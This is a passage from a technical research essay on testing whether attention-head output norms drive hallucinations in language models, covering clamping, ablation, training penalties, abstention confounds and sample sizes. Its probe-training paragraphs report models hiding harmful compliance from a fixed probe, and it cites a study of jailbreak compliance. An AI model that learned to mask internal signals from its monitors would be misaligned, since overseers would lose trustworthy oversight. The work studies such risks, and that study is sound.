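Suppose training halves head A's output from (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). If another head or a feed-forward block learns to add the missing (1.5, 0.5), the residual stream returns to its old value and the model gives the same answer as before. The norm would reach its target while the hallucination rate stayed the same, but this null result wouldn't show that the original norm was irrelevant.

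Compensation is a greater risk here than in ablation because training can create new backup mechanisms, while ablation can only trigger existing ones. The task loss encourages compensation because the original residual stream already produced good predictions on most of the training text. Freezing some of the parameters limits how the model can compensate. Gautam and colleagues, for example, trained small additions to the attention matrices and left the feed-forward weights unchanged, but unselected heads could still learn to replace whatever the penalised heads stopped writing.

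#### Training can hide the signal

The penalty may also remove the signal that revealed an error without stopping the model from making it. If training gives every output of a head a norm of 2, a detector that uses only that norm will have an AUROC of 0.5, even if the model still makes all the same mistakes. A fall in the original detector's AUROC is therefore no evidence that the penalty has reduced hallucinations.

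*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that the danger is real. The researchers penalised models when a probe detected harmful content in their activations. With a fixed probe, the penalty could fall to zero while the models still complied with harmful requests, and newly fitted probes could still detect the harmfulness. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the models became safer and more honest, and harmfulness remained detectable.

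A fixed norm target is more like the fixed probe. Even with updated probes, the safer models often changed the task, wrote placeholder text, or gave empty or broken answers instead of refusing harmful requests. A model that responded to a norm penalty in the same way would hallucinate less, but only because it had stopped answering.

Earlier results were mixed too. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) recounts that in 2024 Papadatos and Freedman made models less sycophantic by penalising a probe's predictions. In 2025, Cundy and Gleave found that training with lie detectors could produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the setup.

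How the signal enters training may explain some of this variation. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding by Fel and colleagues that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even if its score is used in training, as long as no gradient passes through the probe. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes hallucination probes that find invented names in a model's text and grade its corrections. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a grade affects the model only as a reward, with no gradient through the probe. A norm penalty is riskier by this standard because its gradient passes through the quantity that the detector measures.

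After training, researchers should fit a new detector, ideally one that uses the residual stream as well as the head norms. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a study by Nabi in which reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction, but a refitted probe was just as accurate. A detector fitted before training could fail after such a change even if the activations still differed between right and wrong answers.

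Behaviour can also change while the signal remains. *Honesty Is a Race* describes another study, in which Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged models' ability to say "I don't know", although probes fitted before the fine-tuning could still distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If norm regularisation had a similar side effect, the hallucination rate might rise because the model had stopped declining to answer, and the rise would not show whether the norm itself had been preventing errors.

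### Clamping the norm during inference

Norm clamping avoids most of these problems by leaving the parameters alone. While the model runs, the researcher replaces a head output o with

o′ = n · o / ‖o‖

Clamping sets the output's norm to n without changing its direction. Because this involves no training, no component can learn to compensate or mask the signal. The researcher can also clamp a single head at a single position and check the new norm exactly.

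To follow the effect through normalisation, return to the earlier stream at (1, 2), where the first coordinate supports "Paris" and the second supports "Rome". Head A adds (3, 1). Suppose the model now normalises the stream, multiplies both coordinates by 5 to get the scores, and chooses between these two words. The table gives the result of several edits:

| Edit | Head A writes | Stream | Normalised stream | Lead of "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" |
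|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (4, 3) | (1.13, 0.85) | 1.41 | 80% |
| Halve A's output | (1.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (1.00, 1.00) | 0 | 50% |
| Double A's output | (6, 2) | (7, 4) | (1.23, 0.70) | 2.63 | 93% |
| Halve everything | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 1.5) | (1.13, 0.85) | 1.41 | 80% |
| Change A's direction, keep its length | (1, 3) | (2, 5) | (0.53, 1.31) | −3.94 | 2% |

Halving head A's output turns a clear preference for "Paris" into a tie. Halving everything also halves head A's norm but doesn't change the answer, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases by measuring that norm alone.

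Clamping the norm of the head's output helps if the right answer is "Rome", because the head's strength was contributing to an error, but it makes an error more likely if the right answer is "Paris". A head that favours the right answer on most questions will probably do more good when its output norm is large, even if its large outputs also cause some hallucinations.

Clamping one head's output also strengthens the contributions of all the other components. In the unedited run, the normalisation divides the stream by about 3.54. Halving head A's output reduces the divisor to 2.5, so everything the rest of the model contributed to the stream becomes 41% larger after normalisation. Clamping matched control heads by an amount that changes the stream's norm equally would show how much of the effect comes from this strengthening.

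The norm should also stay within the range the head normally produces. A sensible experiment is to clamp the head's output norm on a question the model gets wrong, using the norm typical of correct answers. If the error disappears, the abnormal norm was necessary for it. To test whether the abnormal norm is sufficient, the experimenter would clamp the head on a question the model gets right, using the norm typical of hallucinations. Backup heads may still respond during the run, as they do in ablation, so a null result for one head calls for clamping its likely substitutes too.

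#### Changing direction without changing length

The reverse test keeps the norm and changes the direction:

o′ = ‖o‖ · u

where u is a vector of length 1. In the last row of the table, u points along (1, 3), and the probability of "Paris" falls from 80% to 2%, although the head writes exactly as strongly as before. If clamping had little effect on hallucinations and this edit had a large one, the head's content would matter more than its strength.

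The choice of u needs care. Gautam and colleagues used random directions as a control when studying how training had shifted Gemma's activations. For each prompt, they drew a random vector, scaled it to the average length of the real shifts, added it to the model's activations and measured how later activations moved. The random vectors didn't reproduce the effects of the real shifts at any of the 19 pairs of sites they tested, so the size of the disturbance couldn't explain those effects.

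For hallucinations, a random direction would be a weak control. Gemma's vectors have 2,560 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the edit would mostly erase the head's normal output. It would be better to take u from the same head's output on a rephrased version of the question that the model answers correctly, so that the edited output has a direction the head can produce.

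That pair of runs also makes it possible to separate the effects of length and direction in activation patching. Copying the head's whole output from the correct run changes both. Suppose this lowers the hallucination rate by 8 points, while copying only the length lowers it by 1 and copying only the direction lowers it by 6. Direction would then account for most of the effect, and the remaining point would come from changing both together.

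*HICD*, which spreads attention evenly to make a model worse, offers a hint that the direction of a head's output matters. Jiang and colleagues found that spreading attention produced more useful errors for their decoding method than pruning the same heads. Pruning removes a head's output, whereas flattening its attention leaves an output built from the wrong mixture of tokens. However, the comparison measured the benefit to the final answers, and flattening attention can change the norm of a head's output as well as its direction.

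### What each outcome would support

The table below gives results for norm regularisation. All changes are relative to a model fine-tuned without the penalty. The AUROC is for a new detector fitted after training, and the control column gives the hallucination rate when the penalty is applied to comparable unselected heads.

| Norm of selected heads | Hallucination rate | AUROC of new detector | Rate with control heads | Conclusion |
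|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses target | Any result | Any result | Any result | The manipulation failed, so there is no conclusion about norms |
| Reaches target | Falls | Falls | Unchanged | The norm may be a driver, but so may anything else the penalty changed in those heads |
| Reaches target | Falls | Stays high | Unchanged | As above, and the remaining errors still have a detectable internal difference |
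| Reaches target | Falls | Any result | Falls as much | The effect is general, perhaps because the model answers less or works worse |
| Reaches target | Unchanged | Stays high | Unchanged | The norm was a correlate, or other components compensated |
| Reaches target | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged | The detectable difference has gone but the errors remain, so the signal was a correlate or is now hidden |
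| Reaches target | Rises | Any result | Unchanged | The original norm may have been preventing errors |

Clamping the original model to the same norms can resolve several of the ambiguous rows. If the penalty and clamping both reduce hallucinations, that is strong evidence that the norm drives them. If only the penalty works, training probably changed something other than the norm. If only clamping works, other components probably compensated during training. If neither works, the norm most likely just correlates with hallucinations, unless backup heads also offset the clamping.

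The second row is weaker evidence than it may look, even though the control heads had no effect, because the penalty could have moved the selected heads' attention to different tokens. A comparison with the control heads wouldn't detect that. Researchers should compare each head's attention weights and output direction before and after training. If both changed substantially, the experiment tested a new way of using those heads, and the hallucination rate can't be attributed to their norms.

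### The nearest experiments

Qian and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a head's output norm when they doubled the outputs of helpful heads in a vision-language model, since doubling changes an output's length but not its direction. Accuracy rose slightly. They had chosen the heads using different images and questions, so the gain doesn't come from selecting and testing on the same data.

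Gautam and colleagues compared rescaling heads with removing them for another behaviour, compliance with harmful requests wrapped in a "jailbreak" prompt. They multiplied the outputs of selected heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, or set them to zero. Rescaling had weak and inconsistent effects, even on heads that an ablation sweep had identified as important. The original model complied with 74% of held-out prompts. Zeroing the heads had a much larger effect on these prompts than rescaling did, and left responses to benign instructions close to normal.

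Output norms can still help identify the heads that matter, even when changing the norms moderately has little effect. Gautam and colleagues tried three ways of screening heads before the ablation sweep, and the simplest, the change in a head's output norm, led to the largest reduction in compliance.

These results count somewhat against norm regularisation, which would usually make moderate changes of this kind, but they don't rule it out. The outcome was a yes-or-no label, which could miss a change like the one in the two-word example, where halving the output removed the model's preference for "Paris" without making it prefer "Rome". Zeroing a head also removes any constant signal that later layers depend on, which may exaggerate the contrast with rescaling. And compliance with harmful requests may depend on different heads from hallucination, or on the same heads in a different way.

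Some methods that reduce hallucinations change the norm and direction of head outputs together. *CAI* (2025) adds a precomputed vector to the outputs of selected heads in vision-language models, to move the heads towards a state in which they attend sufficiently to the image. For instance, adding (0, 2) to head A's output of (3, 1) gives (3, 3), which raises the norm from 3.16 to 4.24 and turns the direction towards "Rome". If hallucinations decrease after such an edit, we can't tell whether the change in norm or the change in direction was responsible.

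Suppressing heads can also reduce hallucinations for unhelpful reasons. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) ranked heads within each layer by their attention to the image. Suppressing the low-attention heads reduced hallucinations significantly, but it also shortened the captions and lowered their F1 score, which reflects both how many mentioned objects are real and how many real objects the caption mentions. Suppressing the high-attention heads roughly doubled hallucinations. A norm penalty with a low target could have either effect, depending on which heads' outputs it shrank.

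#### A variance penalty on attention

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, use a term that they call variance regularisation. Despite the name, their method, AFIP, involves no training. While the model runs, it adjusts each head's score for each image token before the softmax:

new score = old score + average − α · variance

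The average and variance describe how strongly a selected group of heads in that layer responds to the token. AFIP aims to raise attention to tokens on which the heads agree and lower it where they disagree. It also brings back attention to the image from earlier in the caption. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 55.4% to 16.8%.

This is a large reduction, but the variance penalty probably didn't cause it. Li and colleagues report that the results changed little with α, which sets the penalty's strength. The rest of the adjustment mostly raises the scores of image tokens, so the benefit may come just from attending more to the image.

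The published formula doesn't measure disagreement properly either. It sums responses over the selected heads but divides by the total number of heads in the layer. Suppose 6 of 32 heads are selected and all 6 respond to a token with a strength of 5. The true average is 5 and the variance is 0, but the formula gives 0.94 and 3.09, so it would penalise the token for disagreement even though the selected heads agree. The mistake may be in the paper but not in the code.

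The figures for different caption lengths are also hard to reconcile. The model always writes its most probable next word, so a caption limited to 256 tokens should begin with the same 128 tokens as one limited to 128. Raising the limit therefore can't lower the share of captions that contain an invented object. Yet with AFIP, LLaVA's share fell from 21.6% at 128 tokens to 15.0% at 256. The two runs must have differed in some other way, such as their settings or photographs.

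*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) applies a related correction that pushes heads towards a shared attention pattern, with a stronger push for heads whose attention over the image is more diffuse. The model mentioned fewer invented objects and about the same number of real ones, so the correction did more than make it mention fewer things. Like AFIP, it changes where heads attend, and any change in their output norms is a side effect.

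#### Penalties on divergence and attribution

Van Dijk didn't test the proposed penalty on extreme attention divergence, which would make attention less concentrated at critical tokens such as names and numbers. The two corrections just described are meant to make attention to the image more concentrated, and their designers report fewer hallucinations. Those results come from vision-language models, so they don't refute the proposal for text, but they are a reason to test making attention more concentrated as well as less.

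Penalising divergence also differs from penalising norms, because a divergence penalty would treat heads A and B identically despite their very different norms. A norm penalty with the same target for both heads would treat them differently. Van Dijk found more concentrated attention on names in general, so a divergence penalty would fall on names that the model gets right as well as on those it invents.

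An earlier study in machine translation also trained a model using an internal explanation of its output. In 2022, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia studied a translation model's hallucinations with feature attribution, which estimates how much each input word contributes to the output. They then added a loss based on these attributions and reported that it substantially reduced hallucinations without retraining the model from scratch. Their loss used the influence of input words rather than the norms of head outputs. A translation model also always has a source sentence to draw on, unlike a language model that answers from memory.

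## Testing for a cause while protecting task performance

A model that makes fewer false statements after an intervention may only be answering fewer questions or writing shorter answers. It may also have lost some of its ability to answer correctly. A test of causation has to distinguish these possibilities from a change in whatever caused the errors.

The following figures are invented. Researchers put 1,000 factual questions to a model, then repeat them under two interventions.

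| Condition | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 600 | 300 | 100 | 30% | 33% |
| Intervention A | 600 | 150 | 250 | 15% | 20% |
| Intervention B | 450 | 150 | 400 | 15% | 25% |

The error rate per question is the share of all 1,000 questions that the model answered wrongly. The error rate per attempt excludes questions the model declined, so its baseline is 300 out of 900. Both interventions halve the error rate per question and lower the error rate per attempt. B also leaves the model with 150 fewer right answers, which readers can't tell from either rate alone.

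On balance, A's 150 extra refusals all replaced wrong answers, while B's 300 replaced right and wrong answers in equal numbers. B still did better than declining at random, which would have left 400 right answers and 200 wrong ones. But a model that simply became more cautious could easily end up with B's figures, because it would decline its least confident answers, which are wrong more often than the rest. Only A's result supports a selective effect on hallucination, and even A did not increase the number of right answers, which stayed at 600.

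*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, includes two models that differ mainly in how often they decline to answer. It classifies each response as matching the reference description, hallucinated or abstained. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference on 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. If every response falls into one of these groups, Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma about 3%.

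An intervention can produce the same kind of difference within one model. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified attention heads and feed-forward blocks that push ten models towards declining to answer. Multiplying these components' outputs by up to 3 reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. This also tests output norms, although it combines heads with feed-forward blocks. The change in norm had a causal effect, mostly on the models' willingness to answer.

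### Measurements that reveal the cost

Researchers should record whether the model answers each question correctly before and after the intervention, because totals can hide changes that cancel out. If the model gets 600 questions right both times, it could still have corrected 50 wrong answers and made 50 new errors.

Accuracy on answerable questions should be measured both with and without the option to decline. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses both settings. After training with the paper's method, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about often obscure subjects. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it answered about 18% of all the questions correctly. Requiring an answer shows whether a model has lost the facts or only become reluctant to state them. If B's accuracy returned to its old level when it had to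 answer, the intervention would have made it more cautious without removing its knowledge.

Abstention should also be measured on questions the model is known to be able to answer. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) does this with recall, the share of known questions that the model still attempts. If we take the baseline's 600 correct answers as what the model knows, B can have kept at most 450 of them, or 75%.

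Length matters most in captions, since invented objects tend to appear near the end. In text-only question answering, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone often detected hallucinations as well as more complicated methods.

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) measured in unusual detail how much their method shortened captions. They trained a small adapter on 32 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and penalised object words whenever those heads attended weakly to the image. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 37% to 23%, but the average caption also shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%.

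Both versions then had the same limit of 128 tokens. An invented object appeared in 51.3% of the original model's captions and 21.5% of the adapted model's, a reduction of 58%. But the original's captions were also longer, averaging 84 words compared with 44. With a limit of 64 tokens, the original wrote about 50 words per caption, and 28.0% of its captions contained an invented object. The adapted model's rate is only 23% lower than that, so much of the 58% reduction seems to come from writing less.

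*Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adjusts for length by counting invented objects per 100 tokens. This corrects too little if the model invents more objects late in a caption. Suppose a 100-token caption contains on average 0.2 invented objects in its first half and 0.8 in its second. Stopping halfway lowers the rate from 1.0 per 100 tokens to 0.4, even though the first half is unchanged. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) instead cuts both models' captions at 64 tokens before scoring them, so it compares the same stretch of each caption. This works as long as the edited model's captions usually reach 64 tokens.

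General benchmarks test abilities that factual questions don't, such as arithmetic or following instructions. Ideally, the unmodified model does moderately well on these benchmarks.

### How much loss to allow

An experiment can show that any loss of accuracy is smaller than a given amount, called the non-inferiority margin, but it can't prove that accuracy stayed exactly the same. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a new treatment passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its difference from the comparator lies above the margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the interval must stay above −2, so an interval from −1.5 to +0.9 passes and one from −2.6 to +0.4 fails, even though the second is compatible with no loss.

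Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose actions, used a preregistered margin of 2 points, about the smallest its paired comparisons could show. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions, reports that five effects fell within ±7 points, but its researchers adopted that margin at a reviewer's suggestion after seeing the outcomes. They rightly label the result exploratory. In the invented example, a 2-point margin would allow a loss of 20 right answers in exchange for 150 fewer wrong ones, while a 7-point margin would allow a loss of 70.

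#### How many questions a two-point margin needs

Both versions of the model should answer the same questions, because a paired comparison removes the noise from differences in question difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general formula. When answers are marked only as correct or not, each question scores +1 if the intervention makes its answer correct, −1 if the answer stops being correct, and 0 if the mark doesn't change. If gains and losses balance, the variance of these scores is D, the share of questions whose mark changes, and the standard error of their average over n questions is √(D/n).

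Planners of non-inferiority trials usually assume that the two treatments are equally good, as *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains. For a margin M, a 95% interval and an 80% chance of passing, the number of questions is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / M²

If 10% of marks change and the margin is 2 points, the required n is 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 1,960. It rises steeply if the intervention causes a small but acceptable loss, because the true loss is then closer to the margin.

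| Questions whose mark changes | Questions needed if accuracy is unchanged | Questions needed if the true loss is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 15,690 |

If each version of the model were tested on a separate set of questions, with an accuracy of 60%, each would need about 9,400 questions. A pilot run is needed to estimate D, the share of marks that change, because the power of a paired test depends on the number of changed marks, as *The Cost of Language* (2026) also points out. With only 1,000 questions and 10% of marks changing, an intervention that did no harm would pass about half the time.

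These figures apply only to independent questions. Several questions about one document, or several phrasings of one question, provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, which multiplies the required number of questions by about nine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions to calculate uncertainty.

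An experiment with several safeguard tests also needs more power in each one. If four independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing, all four will pass 41% of the time. Raising each test's chance to 95% increases the chance that all four pass to 81%, but requires about 3,250 questions per test when 10% of marks change.

### Errors by automated judges

Most studies of hallucination use a language model to grade the answers. Random grading errors make two versions of a model look more alike than they are, which makes improvement harder to show and non-inferiority easier to show. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial unable to detect differences is more likely to lead to a false conclusion of non-inferiority.

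If a judge marks 10% of correct answers as not correct, and 10% of all other replies as correct, a true difference in accuracy shrinks to 80% of its size on average. A loss of 2.4 points would then appear as 1.9 and seem to fall within the margin.

Judging mistakes that depend on the style of an answer are worse, because an intervention can change the style. If the edited model begins to write "It may be Leeds, but I'm not certain", one judge may count this as a wrong answer and another as a refusal. In the invented example, suppose the model still gives 300 wrong answers but hedges 100 of them, and the judge labels 80 of the hedged ones "declined". The recorded hallucination rate falls from 30% to 22%, although the model makes as many false claims as before.

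A second automated judge helps only partly. In their study of false premises, Jiang and colleagues compared two judges' hallucination labels and found a Cohen's kappa between 0.784 and 0.863. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. These values are high, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake. People who don't know which version wrote each answer should mark a random sample from every condition, including refusals. The researchers can then use that sample to correct the judge's rates separately for each version.

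*A Calibrated Instrument* also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unmodified model. If the procedure finds a difference between them, something is wrong with the marking or the statistics. The opposite check uses a deliberately damaged version of the model, where the test should detect the drop in performance.

### A useful head can still cause errors

Preserved task performance supports the claim that an effect is specific to hallucination, but a head can cause hallucinations even if removing it harms performance. For example, a head might respond to the words "capital of" by promoting the country's best-known city. This would help the model answer "Paris" for France but push it towards "Sydney" for Australia, where the answer is Canberra. Removing the head would prevent the error about Australia but might also make the model get France wrong.

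Intervention B might therefore have removed a real cause. Researchers can distinguish this from general damage by predicting which answers should change. If the head promotes famous cities, ablating it should remove correct answers mainly for countries whose capital is their best-known city, and prevent errors mainly for the others. General damage would not be expected to follow this pattern. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that the driving heads may do more than respond to false premises in the two models that lost the most accuracy under MACI, their conditional ablation method. Mistakes by the detector could also explain the loss.

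Preserved accuracy is weak evidence of specificity if the model doesn't use the head on the accuracy test. Removing the famous-city head would not lower accuracy on arithmetic problems, even if the head had supported many right answers about capitals.

### One experiment, in order

The experiment needs three sets of questions that share no facts. Two are for choosing heads, and the third is held out for all tests. Most questions should be ones the model gets right under some phrasings and wrong under others, so that a right answer is available when an error disappears. The held-out set also needs unanswerable questions and ordinary ones the model gets right. Researchers score only the first false claim in each answer because it may influence everything after it.

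Using the first collection, the researchers pick perhaps 20 heads, called the signal heads, whose attention best predicts a wrong answer. They measure attention at the last position of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They then check on new data whether attention in these heads still predicts wrong answers among equally familiar names and within a single task.

The effect heads are another 20 heads, chosen for their causal effect using the second collection. They are the heads whose ablation most lowers the probability of wrong answers, after subtracting its effect on right ones. In a model with 1,024 heads, two unrelated sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average, so even three or four in common would be notable.

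Keeping the sets separate is the main difference from earlier work. Sandhu and colleagues began with heads whose attention to the image dropped around invented objects, then kept the 32 whose ablation had the largest effects. Their screening also covered heads outside the original shortlist. An adapter on these 32 heads worked far better than one on random heads from the same layers, but that comparison didn't include heads chosen by attention alone. The selected-head adapter's results also varied far more than chance would explain, with invented objects in 10% of captions on the 200 images used for the control and 26.5% on the 400 images of the main test.

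The test ablates both sets of heads on the held-out questions, using random and layer-matched heads as controls, after a check that the program removes the intended heads. Huang could resample control sets from effects already measured one head at a time, without running the model again. Here each control set needs its own run of complete answers. With 20 control sets, the number Nguyen and colleagues used, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a convincing result needs more than 20 sets.

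The effect heads show whether the experiment can detect an effect. If ablating them changes nothing on new questions, a null result for the signal heads means little. That can happen, because heads don't always have the effect they were selected for. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing components they had classed as promoting answers made the models switch from declining to answering far more often (31.7%) than from answering to declining (3.4%), the opposite of what that classification would predict.

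Ablating the signal heads should reduce errors if those heads actively push the model toward a wrong answer. If errors arise because the heads fail to supply a fact, ablation should increase errors. The test is then to replace each head's output with its output on a phrasing of the question that the model answers correctly.

The researchers clamp the signal heads' output norms, as described earlier, on both wrong and right answers, and do the same to matched heads.

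With the intervention still in place, the researchers restore the saved original outputs at the last prompt position, where the text is the same in both runs. Restoring every altered output must reproduce the original answer exactly if the code is correct, so this only tests the code. Restoring a few heads at a time shows which ones bring the error back.

Training with the norm penalty comes last because it is the hardest step to interpret. Afterwards, the researchers copy the signal heads' outputs from the original model into the trained model and see whether the errors return.

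The four causal structures predict the following results:

| Step | Attention causes the error | A forming error changes attention | A common cause changes both | The data or labels create the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the signal on new data | Persists in matched questions | Appears only once earlier layers favour the wrong answer | Disappears when the common cause is held fixed | Disappears when the data or marking change |
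| Compare the two sets of heads | Overlap above chance | Overlap near chance | Overlap near chance | Overlap near chance |
| Ablate the signal heads | Errors change more than with matched heads | Same as matched heads | Same as matched heads | Same as matched heads |
| Ablate the effect heads | Errors fall | Errors fall | Errors fall | Errors fall |
| Clamp the signal heads' norms | Errors change if the norm matters | Same as matched heads | Same as matched heads | Same as matched heads |
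| Restore the signal heads' outputs | The effect reverses | No specific effect to reverse | No specific effect to reverse | No specific effect to reverse |
| Train with the penalty | Errors fall if the norm matters, and return with the old outputs | Same as control training | Same as control training | Same as control training |

The last three columns differ only in the first row. The table covers only cases with a single structure, but more than one could be present. For example, unfamiliar names could change the attention of the signal heads, and that change could then cause hallucinations. Matching for familiarity would then weaken the signal, but ablating the heads would still have an effect.

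Before starting, the researchers should state the smallest effect they would care about, say 3 points on the share of wrong answers. The claim that the signal heads drive hallucinations fails if ablating the effect heads works as expected but the 95% interval for the difference between ablating the signal heads and ablating layer-matched heads lies entirely within 3 points of zero. An interval from −4 to +1 would leave the claim undecided. With 2,000 questions and 10% of labels differing between the two ablations, the interval extends about 1.4 points each way, plus some uncertainty from the choice of control heads. To refute the claim for that model and kind of question, the result should also hold when the researchers ablate likely backup heads at the same time, and when they copy in outputs from correctly answered phrasings.

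### Intervening only when a detector fires

A conditional intervention leaves most answers unchanged, so it protects accuracy better than a permanent one, but its results depend on the quality of the detector as well as on the heads.

Return to the invented baseline of 600 right and 300 wrong answers. Suppose permanent ablation prevents half of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. A detector catches 80% of the questions headed for a wrong answer and flags 10% of those headed for a right one. If ablation works equally well on flagged and unflagged questions, the alternatives compare like this:

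| Intervention | Wrong answers prevented | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate on every question | 150 | 60 |
| Ablate when the detector fires | 120 | 6 |
| Ablate equally often, at random | 50 | 20 |
| Decline when the detector fires | 240 | 60 |

The condition in the last row prevents the most errors without any ablation. A good detector can make almost any response to its warnings look effective, so evidence about the heads has to come from the permanent ablation and from using the same detector to trigger ablation of matched heads. Jiang and colleagues sensibly read MACI's detector from different heads than the ones MACI removes, so that the ablation wouldn't disturb the detector. But this doesn't separate the detector's contribution to the final result from that of the removed heads.

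Two studies matched how often an intervention was triggered so they could isolate the effect of its timing. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) added a fixed vector to LLaVA-1.5-7B's residual stream whenever a risk score passed a threshold. This lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 53.0% to 32.0%. Making the threshold easier to pass when the model had been uncertain about its previous word lowered the share further, to 29.0%.

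The adjusted trigger also fired more often, so they compared it with a fixed threshold that fired on the same 58% of steps. The fixed threshold reached 30.5%, so half of the extra 3 points came from intervening more often. The other 1.5 points may be due to better timing, but all of these percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 captions, and the difference would then be only three captions.

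*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used attention to decide when to intervene during decoding. Its detector is based on attention from the words leading up to an object's name and reached an AUROC of about 0.91 in two vision-language models. When the detector fires, the system applies contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of words that a deliberately distorted run also favours. The detector fired on about 70% of steps. On 100 photographs, averaged over five decoding methods, 32.4% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 36.9% when contrastive decoding was applied to a random 70% of steps and 36.4% when it was applied to all steps. The captions also covered more of the real objects (44.8%, against 40.8% with random triggering), so the improvement didn't come from mentioning less.

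Attention therefore helped to choose when to intervene. However, contrastive decoding changes the word probabilities without repairing the attention pattern that triggered the detector, so the result is good evidence for the detector but doesn't show whether that pattern causes errors. Hu and colleagues also found that, in most settings, selective triggering rescued around 60% of the answers that constant intervention had made worse, but spoiled some that constant intervention had improved.
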